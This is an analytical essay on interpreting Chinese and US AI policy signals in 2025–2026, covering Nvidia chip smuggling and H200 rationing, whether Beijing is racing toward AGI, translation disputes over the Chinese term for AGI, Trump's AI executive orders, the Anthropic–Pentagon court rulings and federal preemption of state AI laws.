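Licensed sales do not include smuggled chips. On 3 December 2026 Huang, whom the board had reinstated, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

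*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators from both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang denied Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. The Justice Department is also investigating.

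Smuggling shows that some Chinese buyers want more Nvidia chips than the two governments allow, which fits Bishop's view of the companies' preferences, but it does not show whether Beijing approves. China's import figures leave out both smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies keep abroad, so they understate how much those companies use foreign chips. This weakens Bishop's claim that the two countries are building separate AI systems.

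### Settled policy, bargaining or anger

Bishop attributed the refusals to a settled policy of replacing Nvidia. He also considered that Beijing might have been bargaining, turning down weak chips to win approval for Blackwell and looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

Another explanation is that American officials provoked Beijing. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States did not sell China even its third-best chips and aimed to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting. A China Daily article quoted them as evidence of a deliberate American strategy.

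The April speech does not show which of these explanations is right, because Xi would probably have called for Chinese chips under any of them. A government that wants independence in ten years may still buy the best foreign chips now, and one that is bargaining has good reason to advertise its alternatives.

Beijing's response to the H200 is much better evidence. The next table starts by giving each of the three explanations a one-in-three chance. Assuming each explanation in turn is true, it multiplies this by the chance of seeing the speech, then by the chance of seeing almost no H200 imports for months, followed by small batches. It rescales the results after each step so that they add up to 100%. The likelihoods are rough judgements.

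| Explanation | Chance of the speech | Probability after the speech | Chance of the H200 response | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled policy | 90% | 36% | 60% | 69% |
| Bargaining | 80% | 32% | 20% | 21% |
| Anger at Lutnick's remark | 80% | 32% | 10% | 10% |

The speech barely changes the probability of either explanation. The bargaining explanation is weak because Chinese firms should have ordered many H200s soon after December 2025, though Beijing may still have been waiting for Blackwell. Anger at Lutnick's remark is an even weaker explanation, because Beijing was still limiting the first H200 batches when they arrived about a year later.

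The explanations can also overlap. Bishop thought that Lutnick had strengthened security officials and companies such as Huawei, which already wanted to exclude Nvidia. The sales of autumn 2026 suggest that Beijing has a settled goal but adjusts imports according to how much Chinese chipmakers can supply. The evidence for this is thin because reports of the CAC's order in September 2025 and of the limits in August 2026 both came from the Financial Times' unnamed sources, so there is no official text to compare with the speech.

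### The same words without the same action

Xi had wanted China to control core AI technologies since at least 2018, but in 2025 Chinese companies were still buying so many Nvidia chips that Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion when Washington barred the H20. They shifted only slightly towards Chinese chips in between. Zhang (2024) noted that Baidu ordered 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023, the same year Microsoft reportedly ordered 150,000 of Nvidia's H100s. A forecaster who drew Bishop's conclusion from the 2018 session would have been wrong for almost seven years.

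Xi's mention of chips and software in 2025 justifies giving that speech more weight. But the market had also changed, because American controls had left Nvidia with only weakened chips to offer China, and Chinese companies were getting better at making their own. In August 2025 Bishop discussed a report that China's capacity to make 7-nanometre chips, which are far behind Nvidia's best, would grow significantly within months. He asked whether that would give officials the confidence to squeeze Nvidia out. Three weeks later, regulators were reported to have compared Chinese and American chips, which suggests he was right to ask.

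The official wording stayed much the same while Beijing's conduct changed. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's five-year plan of March 2026, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes that the plan calls for "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI. Within five months, Beijing was letting in H200 chips. A reader who waited for new wording from Xi would have missed both the refusals of 2025 and the limited imports of 2026.

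## Whether China is racing to build AGI

China's leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. It is much less clear whether the Chinese government is trying to do so. American politicians and companies often describe a race between the two countries, and ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that this assumes China is sprinting towards AGI too. Analysts have used the same Chinese documents to argue for and against that assumption.

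"Racing" can mean that companies are competing to build AGI first, that the government has adopted AGI as a national goal, or that the state is running a crash programme to reach it. There is strong evidence that companies are competing, but no public evidence of a crash programme. Whether readers conclude that AGI is a national goal depends largely on how they translate one Chinese term.

### The case for a race

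Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes its case from documents, beginning with the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, which includes mathematical models and theory for general AI among its research subjects. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had returned from a career in computer vision at UCLA. According to its brochure, the institute founded a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023.

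Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI in May 2023. It promised to pool computing power from several clouds, create open datasets for training, and fund research on large models. It also wanted to explore new paths to AGI through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment. Anhui province adopted its own three-year plan. A competition there in December 2023 drew more than 300 teams, with subsidies for some winners that set up in the province. In April 2025 Shanghai started a research programme that divided AGI into subfields.

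Jamestown also argues that Beijing could be pursuing AGI even as it promotes the use of AI. Widespread use brings in money and political support, and frontier research keeps the technology in Chinese hands, so a government that wanted AGI would promote both. This is a good reason not to treat adoption targets as proof that Beijing is indifferent to AGI, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because plans for research and plans for adoption would both count in its favour. Jamestown even reads Xi's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although he did not use the term.

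#### Wuhan's social simulator

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a CSET study, goes further and describes AGI as China's national goal. It covers two projects in one development zone. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a general AI platform that would bring AI into Wuhan's industries. In November 2022 a Peking University institute opened nearby, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

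The simulator models a society of millions of people. Its designers want officials to use it to test the long-term effects of policies and to manage large cities. Hannas and colleagues think AI connected to a real city in this way could keep learning from it and develop into AGI without the vast datasets that American companies use. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, asked for similar simulations in its January 2025 guide to research on general AI.

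Much of this evidence comes from scientists describing their own projects, and scientists who depend on state money have reason to promise a lot. The hardware is also modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). If this figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic that AI centres usually quote, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while American companies build clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

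Zhu's approach, which he calls "small data, big tasks", is meant to need less computing power, so the size of the centre doesn't refute the study. However, the Chinese models that came closest to the best American ones in 2026 were large models from companies such as Moonshot AI, not products of the Wuhan institutes.

#### What the city plans add

Local governments copy central priorities and compete for investment, so a city might publish a plan for general AI even if national leaders did not care about AGI. An institution's name is also weak evidence that a city is pursuing AGI. Chongqing has an Institute for General AI, but the main adoption target in its July 2026 AI plan is a rate above 90% for AI devices and agents by 2030, the same figure as in the State Council's AI Plus opinions. The city also wants its core AI industries to exceed 250 billion yuan.

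### The proposal for an American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US start a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The urgency of the proposal depended on what China was doing or might soon do.

The Chinese texts available by then were weak evidence of a national race to build AGI. Analysts cite the line in the 2017 plan, a phrase in the summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting, and local measures such as those of Beijing and Anhui. By their descriptions, none of these set up a national AGI programme with a budget, a deadline and a ministry in charge.

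Ten months later Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that there was still no sign of such a large investment. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. In their view, American companies were racing each other and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

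The Commission's later work fits this account better than its proposal does. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) observed in April that Chinese leaders had so far pressed companies less on how they trained models than on using Chinese chips. A government directing a race to AGI would probably take more interest in training.

China could still have a secret programme, like the original Manhattan Project. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026) finds this possibility unconvincing. He argues that if Beijing wanted to hide its interest in AGI, it would probably stop company founders from talking about it so often. His better argument is that a large programme would also affect things outsiders can see, such as chip imports and who controls the data centres.

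### The case that Beijing mainly wants AI to be used

AI Plus, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets adoption targets without mentioning AGI. Two of its 14 numbered items, on models and on computing power, deal directly with building stronger systems. They support research on several technical paths and work on very large computing clusters. Most of the others are about using AI in science, industry, shops, schools and government, or about the data, software and staff this would need. The State Council wants China to have fully entered a stage of "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

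Jamestown interprets the targets for AI agents as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. This stretches the term considerably, since a phone assistant that can order dinner would presumably count towards the 90% target.

The targets may not be meant literally. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* describes the 70% and 90% figures as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. If so, Beijing could miss the 2027 target without much consequence, and a forecaster would learn little from the miss, though the figures would still be good evidence of priorities.

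The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also emphasizes AI applications over AGI. In its October 2025 proposal for the plan, the party's Central Committee called for China to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", according to Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. The final text, which the legislature approved in March 2026, devotes half a sentence to AGI. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

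Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, noted that the government's annual work report, published at the same time, left out AGI. She concluded that Beijing sees AGI as a legitimate subject for researchers but not as urgent. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models.

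The plan's list of frontier technologies also sets only modest goals for AI. In Euclera's English version, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the AI entry covers chips, basic software, new model designs, data security, and research on key algorithms, including ways to understand how they work. It has no numerical targets, although planners set them elsewhere for nuclear power (about 110 gigawatts) and advanced 5G base stations (500,000).

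A line in the plan's brain science entry gives more support to the view that China is racing to build AGI. The planners want to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Costigan thought the half-sentence was as close as the plan came to AGI, but this line is arguably closer, and "build" is a stronger verb than "explore". Still, the line is the last item in an entry mostly about brain research and health.

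Chan suggests three reasons why Beijing might value AI highly but not AGI. Chinese officials and technology leaders seem less sure than Americans that today's methods will lead to AGI soon. They also doubt that the first country to reach it would keep its lead. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy and sometimes surpass a technique once someone else has proved it works, as they did with electric cars. Finally, officials treat AI as a general technology like electricity or the internet, which no country won. AI Plus resembles the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015.

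### One term, two translations

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". American companies use "AGI" for a system as capable as a person, but the Chinese term, read as "general-purpose AI", could describe any chatbot that can write, translate and answer questions.

A half-sentence in the five-year plan calls for China to "explore" development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English-speaking readers understood it differently depending on the translation they read.

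| Source | Translation | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) | "artificial general intelligence" | China is looking for a way to AGI |
| Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) | "Artificial General Intelligence" | A major national policy document mentions AGI for the first time |
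| Triolo, in DigiChina | "artificial general intelligence" | AGI is part of a wider and more ambitious technology agenda |
| Costigan, in DigiChina | "general-purpose AI" | China wants AI with many uses, and is in no hurry |

The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026) presented the sentence as a declaration and called it concerning. A commenter objected that "general-purpose" was the better translation, and a reply accepted that this "certainly changes things". One participant argued that a phrase in a five-year plan should carry more weight than the same phrase in 2017, because officials' promotions usually depend on the plan.

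Xinhua's translation carries some authority because Xinhua is the state news agency. But its translators may have used the most familiar English term without meaning to take a side in an American argument.

The best Chinese evidence is a 2023 People's Daily article published after that year's Politburo meeting. It contrasts general AI with specialised AI, which can only do particular tasks, and Chan takes this as support for the milder meaning. But the article also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as able to reason from one case to another as people do and to solve unfamiliar problems creatively, which is much more than a chatbot with many uses. Chan's excerpt doesn't include the rest of the American idea, in which AGI goes on to improve itself and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. "AGI" may therefore be a fair translation of the technology Beijing has in mind but still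 mislead Americans about how urgently Beijing wants it.

Official usage also varies between documents. At a June 2025 meeting on large models, MIIT used *tongyong* for models that serve many industries rather than one. Jamestown cites the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but "general-purpose" is the natural reading of *tongyong* there.

The choice of translation affects how much the half-sentence should change a forecast. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that Beijing had made human-level AI a national goal. If the half-sentence means human-level AI, it might be three times as likely to appear under such a goal as without one, which would raise the probability to 43%. If it means general-purpose AI, almost any government might have written it, and the probability stays at 20%. A reader who thinks the two meanings are equally likely would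 arrive at about 31%. The ratio of three is on the high side, because a government that had settled on AGI would probably have planned more than exploration.

### What companies want and what they can afford

Chinese companies are far less ambiguous, and several of their leaders use the English acronym. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says he named his company after the attempt to reach it. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards a superintelligence that would surpass people and keep improving itself. In January 2026 leading developers debated AGI at a Tsinghua University event called the AGI-Next Frontier Summit (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, 2026).

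Since then some have turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang Jie, co-founder of the model developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), considers self-improvement a critical path to AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) held that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than Americans do, with a few exceptions such as Liang and Wu. With Moonshot and Zhipu added, the exceptions include many of the country's best-known developers.

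These ambitions are not evidence of state orders. Charles Sun of Yale wrote in DigiChina's forum that the government does not tell firms which models to build but makes some choices cheaper, for example through a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Those incentives reward the use of Chinese chips but don't specifically reward work on AGI.

#### Money and computing power

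China spends far less on AI than the United States. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese investment as a fraction of the American total. Chinese labs also have fewer advanced chips, and Chan told Scientific American that they "talk about" this shortage all the time.

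Low spending doesn't necessarily mean modest aims, since a company that can't buy enough chips will spend less however much it wants AGI. The comparison is also uneven because the $650 billion is private money. If that spending counts as a race to AGI, so do the efforts of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Beijing's rationing of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence of the state's aims, because the state chose to do it.

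#### The gap between the models

The performance gap between Chinese and American models was small by late 2026, though its size depended on the test. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American lead. Two months later VandeHei wrote in Axios that most experts put the gap at about half a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI had put open models, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

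A 2026 article in The Wire China argued that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 showed analysts had been wrong to take Beijing's focus on deploying AI as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI was coming and mattered most. The criticism is fair for anyone who thought Chinese labs were ignoring the frontier, but it doesn't refute Chan, who had said in February that the companies wanted AGI and the policymakers seemed not to.

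The gap doesn't show what the state wants, because strong companies would narrow it with or without a national programme. It may also make the Chinese labs look more capable than they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation for Chinese performance. To the extent that distillation matters, it helps a developer keep up more than it helps one take the lead.

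### What each view predicts

Chan is one of the few analysts in this debate to name signs that would count against his own view. If Beijing were racing, he wrote, it would import as many H200s as possible, centralise computing power, and move from open models to closed ones. The table adds two more signs and compares both views with events up to December 2026. The forecasts run to the end of 2028.

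| Sign | If the state is racing to AGI | If adoption comes first | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | Beijing admits as many as Washington allows | Beijing rations them to protect Chinese chipmakers | Rationed, with larger sales in autumn 2026 |
| Computing power | The state takes over companies' chips for one training programme | Companies keep their chips, and a national network shares capacity | No reported takeover |
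| Best models | Beijing makes labs close them | Labs keep releasing them | Still open, but Beijing was reportedly considering export limits |
| National plans | A programme for AGI with a budget and a deadline | More targets for the use of AI | Half a sentence on AGI, and the 90% target |
| Self-training AI | Officials fund it or leave it alone | Officials restrict it until people can control it | Untested |

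The chip forecast has had the clearest test, and the result favours Chan. But the test assumes a short race. A government that expected AGI in the 2030s might ration Nvidia's chips now so that Chinese chips would be good enough by then. Beijing would do the same if it only wanted independence from foreign chips.

The evidence on computing power is similar. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, explained in DigiChina's forum that the national computing network is meant to send work to underused data centres and make better use of scarce hardware. But Beijing also wants to explore very large computing clusters, and a state cluster reserved for a few labs would look much more like a race.

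China's policy on open models is the least settled sign of whether it is racing to build AGI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, lab leaders said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Xi again praised open source at the conference. But Beijing was reportedly considering at the time whether to limit exports of the most advanced Chinese models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) also described possible limits on sending key training data abroad.

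If Beijing closes its best models, it may do so for safety rather than to win a race, because a model that can find flaws in widely used software is dangerous to release openly. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* considers three futures for Chinese AI: few restrictions, a controlled release of the most dangerous models to trusted users, and full nationalisation. Officials could nationalise the labs either to stop a dangerous model from spreading or to build AGI faster. A forecaster would have to see what they did with the labs afterwards to tell which.

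Jamestown's forecasts have a mixed record. In October 2025 it expected Beijing to set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents in the short run, and to launch new national programmes for large models later. Chongqing's plan has a target for agents, although the State Council had already set the figure. The five-year plan's entry on frontier AI has no target for model capability, and no publicly reported national programme for AGI had appeared by early December 2026.

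The party journal Qiushi weakened part of the case against a race on 16 November 2026, when it warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that pursues unintended aims and threatens humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in so authoritative an outlet, though some Chinese readers take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". Chan argued in February that official statements showed no expectation of a sudden leap, which is harder to maintain now. VandeHei's claim in September that Beijing does not worry about rogue AI looks wrong, especially since TC260 had covered loss of control at length in its safety framework ten days earlier.

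The Qiushi article does not show that Beijing has joined a race. Leaders who thought an intelligence explosion was possible might hurry to cause one first, or might tighten control over the companies most likely to cause one. The article did not call for slowing down, though. Chatham House interprets official policy as opposing AI that trains itself beyond human control, which in China means beyond the control of party bodies such as the CAC.

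Zhipu's plan for a self-training model could force officials to choose between control and progress toward AGI. If the CAC requires human approval for each round of training, or delays the model's release, that would support the view that Beijing puts control first. If the CAC lets Zhipu proceed and a ministry supplies the chips, that would be stronger evidence of a state-backed race than any city plan so far.

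## The United States: speeches, court cases and state laws

In China, a speech, a court ruling and a city regulation can all be clues to one leadership's plans, because the Communist Party has authority over the people who write them. Nobody has that kind of authority over the White House, Congress, the courts and the 50 states, and in 2025 and 2026 they often worked against each other on AI. The best early signs of federal policy were leaked drafts of executive orders, which presidents sign to direct federal agencies. These were much more useful than President Donald Trump's public remarks.

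### Trump on hoaxes and guardrails

Reading a leader's words line by line makes sense if officials prepared them to express a settled view that ministries must then act on. Xi's remarks to the Politburo come close to fitting that description, but Trump's remarks on AI in the autumn of 2026 do not.

On 13 September Trump warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails, according to Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI destroying the world was a hoax and that he was "the Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

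Fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, Trump hosted technology executives for a safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Anyone who had treated the remark as policy would have expected the White House to ignore AI safety. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

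Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in early November he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump had already accepted some guardrails on 13 September, the day before he called the risk a hoax, so his November remark did not mark a change of position, even though comparing it with the September posts shows the kind of change in wording that China-watchers look for. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that Washington will impose mandatory tests on frontier models within a year. If Trump would accept guardrails in public 60% of the time when such a rule was coming and 50% of the time when it was not, the likelihood ratio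 is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 12%.

The texts he signed were more consistent than his speeches. In June he issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Section 3 rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The September accord was also voluntary, though its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". A forecaster who ignored the speeches and expected voluntary arrangements would have been right in June and September and, as far as the published record shows, still right in early December.

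Appointments may be more informative than remarks, as they often are in China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees frontier AI mainly as a security problem. But Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Two months is also too short to test this interpretation.

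#### An order about vocabulary

The United States now has its own fixed wording too. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and asked Congress to write the term into law, Basu reports.

The order uses "superintelligence" for whatever agencies used to call AI, though researchers usually reserve the word for AI far more capable than people. A China-watcher applying the usual rules might therefore wrongly conclude that Washington had just made building such AI a national goal. A program that counted the word in federal documents would also record the change of label as a leap in ambition.

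### Leaked drafts and late phone calls

On 18 November 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that overregulation by the states threatened AI investment. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that his administration circulated a six-page draft order against state AI laws the next day. The post was a signal of the policy, but the draft was far more detailed, and officials must already have been writing it when he posted.

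Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* printed the full text of a draft order that would create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump signed an order on the subject that December, and it kept the task force, as the Chinese law scholars Liu and Li (2026) note in *2026全球AI立法大变局* ("The great change in global AI legislation in 2026").

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to the signing of the order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning to warn that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, citing the Washington Post,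 reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to the president before he decided.

Politico published the leaked draft the next day, and Trump signed an order on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as "nearly identical" to the leak. The order made the word "Abandons" in Tech Policy Press's headline out of date within two weeks. Neither the invitation nor the cancellation had been a good guide to what would happen next.

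Frazier and Rozenshtein were more careful, writing on 26 May that the administration's next step was "anyone's guess" and noting that a faction reportedly including Bessent still wanted the order signed. They also argued that voluntary measures were the most this administration would accept, a forecast that has held so far. They gave no probability for either judgement.

Both leaked drafts became orders, so the rule of succession, (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), gives a 75% chance that the next one will. That is probably too high, since leaked drafts that never become orders are easier to forget. The leak of May 2026 also came only 11 days before the signing, whereas the CAC's drafts gave at least three months' notice.

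#### Reading the changes between drafts

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compared the order's May draft with the signed text, much as analysts of China compare versions of its policy documents. It found two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's early access to a model from as much as 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also had agencies consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly.

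The shorter window matters to companies. The second change isn't necessarily a demotion for NIST, because the order uses the same form for other agencies, such as the Secretary of War "through" the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). A lawyer tidying the draft would have made the same edit. It is also easy to read too much into an odd phrase in a Chinese text, and outsiders usually can't compare drafts to see whether the phrase is just house style.

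### Two rulings on Anthropic

China's typical cases show the message officials want to send, but American federal judges do not answer to the president. One of them ruled against the Pentagon a month before an appeals court ruled for it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

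In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

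The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) shows that the government's aim did not change between August and September. The court rulings, read as signs of policy, would have suggested a retreat and then a tougher line. Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, 112 days before the appeals ruling. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, and limits waivers to one year. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* summed up the instruction to the military as never letting "a vendor pull the plug".

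The government's court arguments are also more informative than the judgments, because the government chose them. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk, and the majority agreed, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Every developer that updates its models has the same ability, so the argument reaches well beyond a dispute over two clauses in one contract. But lawyers choose arguments to win cases, so a filing can overstate their client's concerns. The memorandum is better evidence because no lawsuit required the White House to write it.

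Unlike Chinese typical cases, a published decision by the appeals court binds its later panels and the trial court below it, so it is a sound basis for forecasting the next dispute over the same designation power. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

### State laws that Washington wants to override

Beijing lets cities try out rules partly so that it can adopt the ones it likes. American states need no permission to legislate, and they have produced far more AI law than Congress has. Liu and Li count 150 state AI acts that took effect in 2025 and more than 1,500 bills before state legislatures in 2026. If the 2026 bills yield a similar number of laws, about one in ten will pass, so a single bill is weak evidence of what even its own state will do.

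In China a wave of similar local rules may mean that a national rule is on the way. In the United States the wave led the federal government to try to cancel the local rules:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In November 2025 Republican lawmakers circulated new language to block enforcement of the state laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
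- In December 2025 Trump created the litigation task force. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order sends lawyers to court instead.
- On 20 March 2026 the White House published a national legislative framework that would put federal AI rules above state ones and opposed a new federal AI regulator.

Like a State Council opinion, the framework sets out what the executive wants. Chinese ministries have to carry out the State Council's opinions, but Congress can ignore the White House, so the framework's effect was uncertain even though its aims were clear.

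The first test came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

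The override had shrunk by the time the two introduced the bill on 23 July. According to Liu and Li, it covers disclosure of catastrophic risks from frontier models, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their powers over how people use AI and over children's safety. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict or halt a model if an auditor found an imminent risk of catastrophe. Giving this power to an existing department fits the White House's objection to a new regulator, but the power differs greatly from the voluntary scheme Trump had signed seven weeks earlier.

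The dispute over federal efforts to override state AI laws was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every such effort since December 2025.

State laws helped to forecast the subjects of federal bills, though they were a much poorer guide to whether Congress would pass anything. California, Connecticut and New York had adopted rules on AI companions before two House members introduced a chatbot bill in July 2026 that would require monthly checks for suicide risk and emotional dependence. But these subjects were in the news everywhere, and China's CAC had finished rules on the same dangers in April.

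Company lobbying also makes state laws harder to interpret. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for the state laws they prefer while there is no federal law. When several states adopt similar wording, the most likely source may be a company or an advocacy group, whereas in China it would usually be the central government.

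### What NIST drafts can foreshadow

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, drafts voluntary technical texts with companies, as China's TC260 does. But the CAC can issue binding rules on the subjects TC260 covers, and no US federal agency has the CAC's general power to write binding rules for AI services.

NIST's most relevant text before the June order was its draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, whose second version came out in January 2025. In it, NIST recommended that developers assess, before release, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The order also covered testing before release, but only for cyber capabilities. Under the order, the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test, and NIST has only a consulting role. Someone forecasting from the public draft would have guessed the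 order's subject, but not who would be in charge or how much would be secret.

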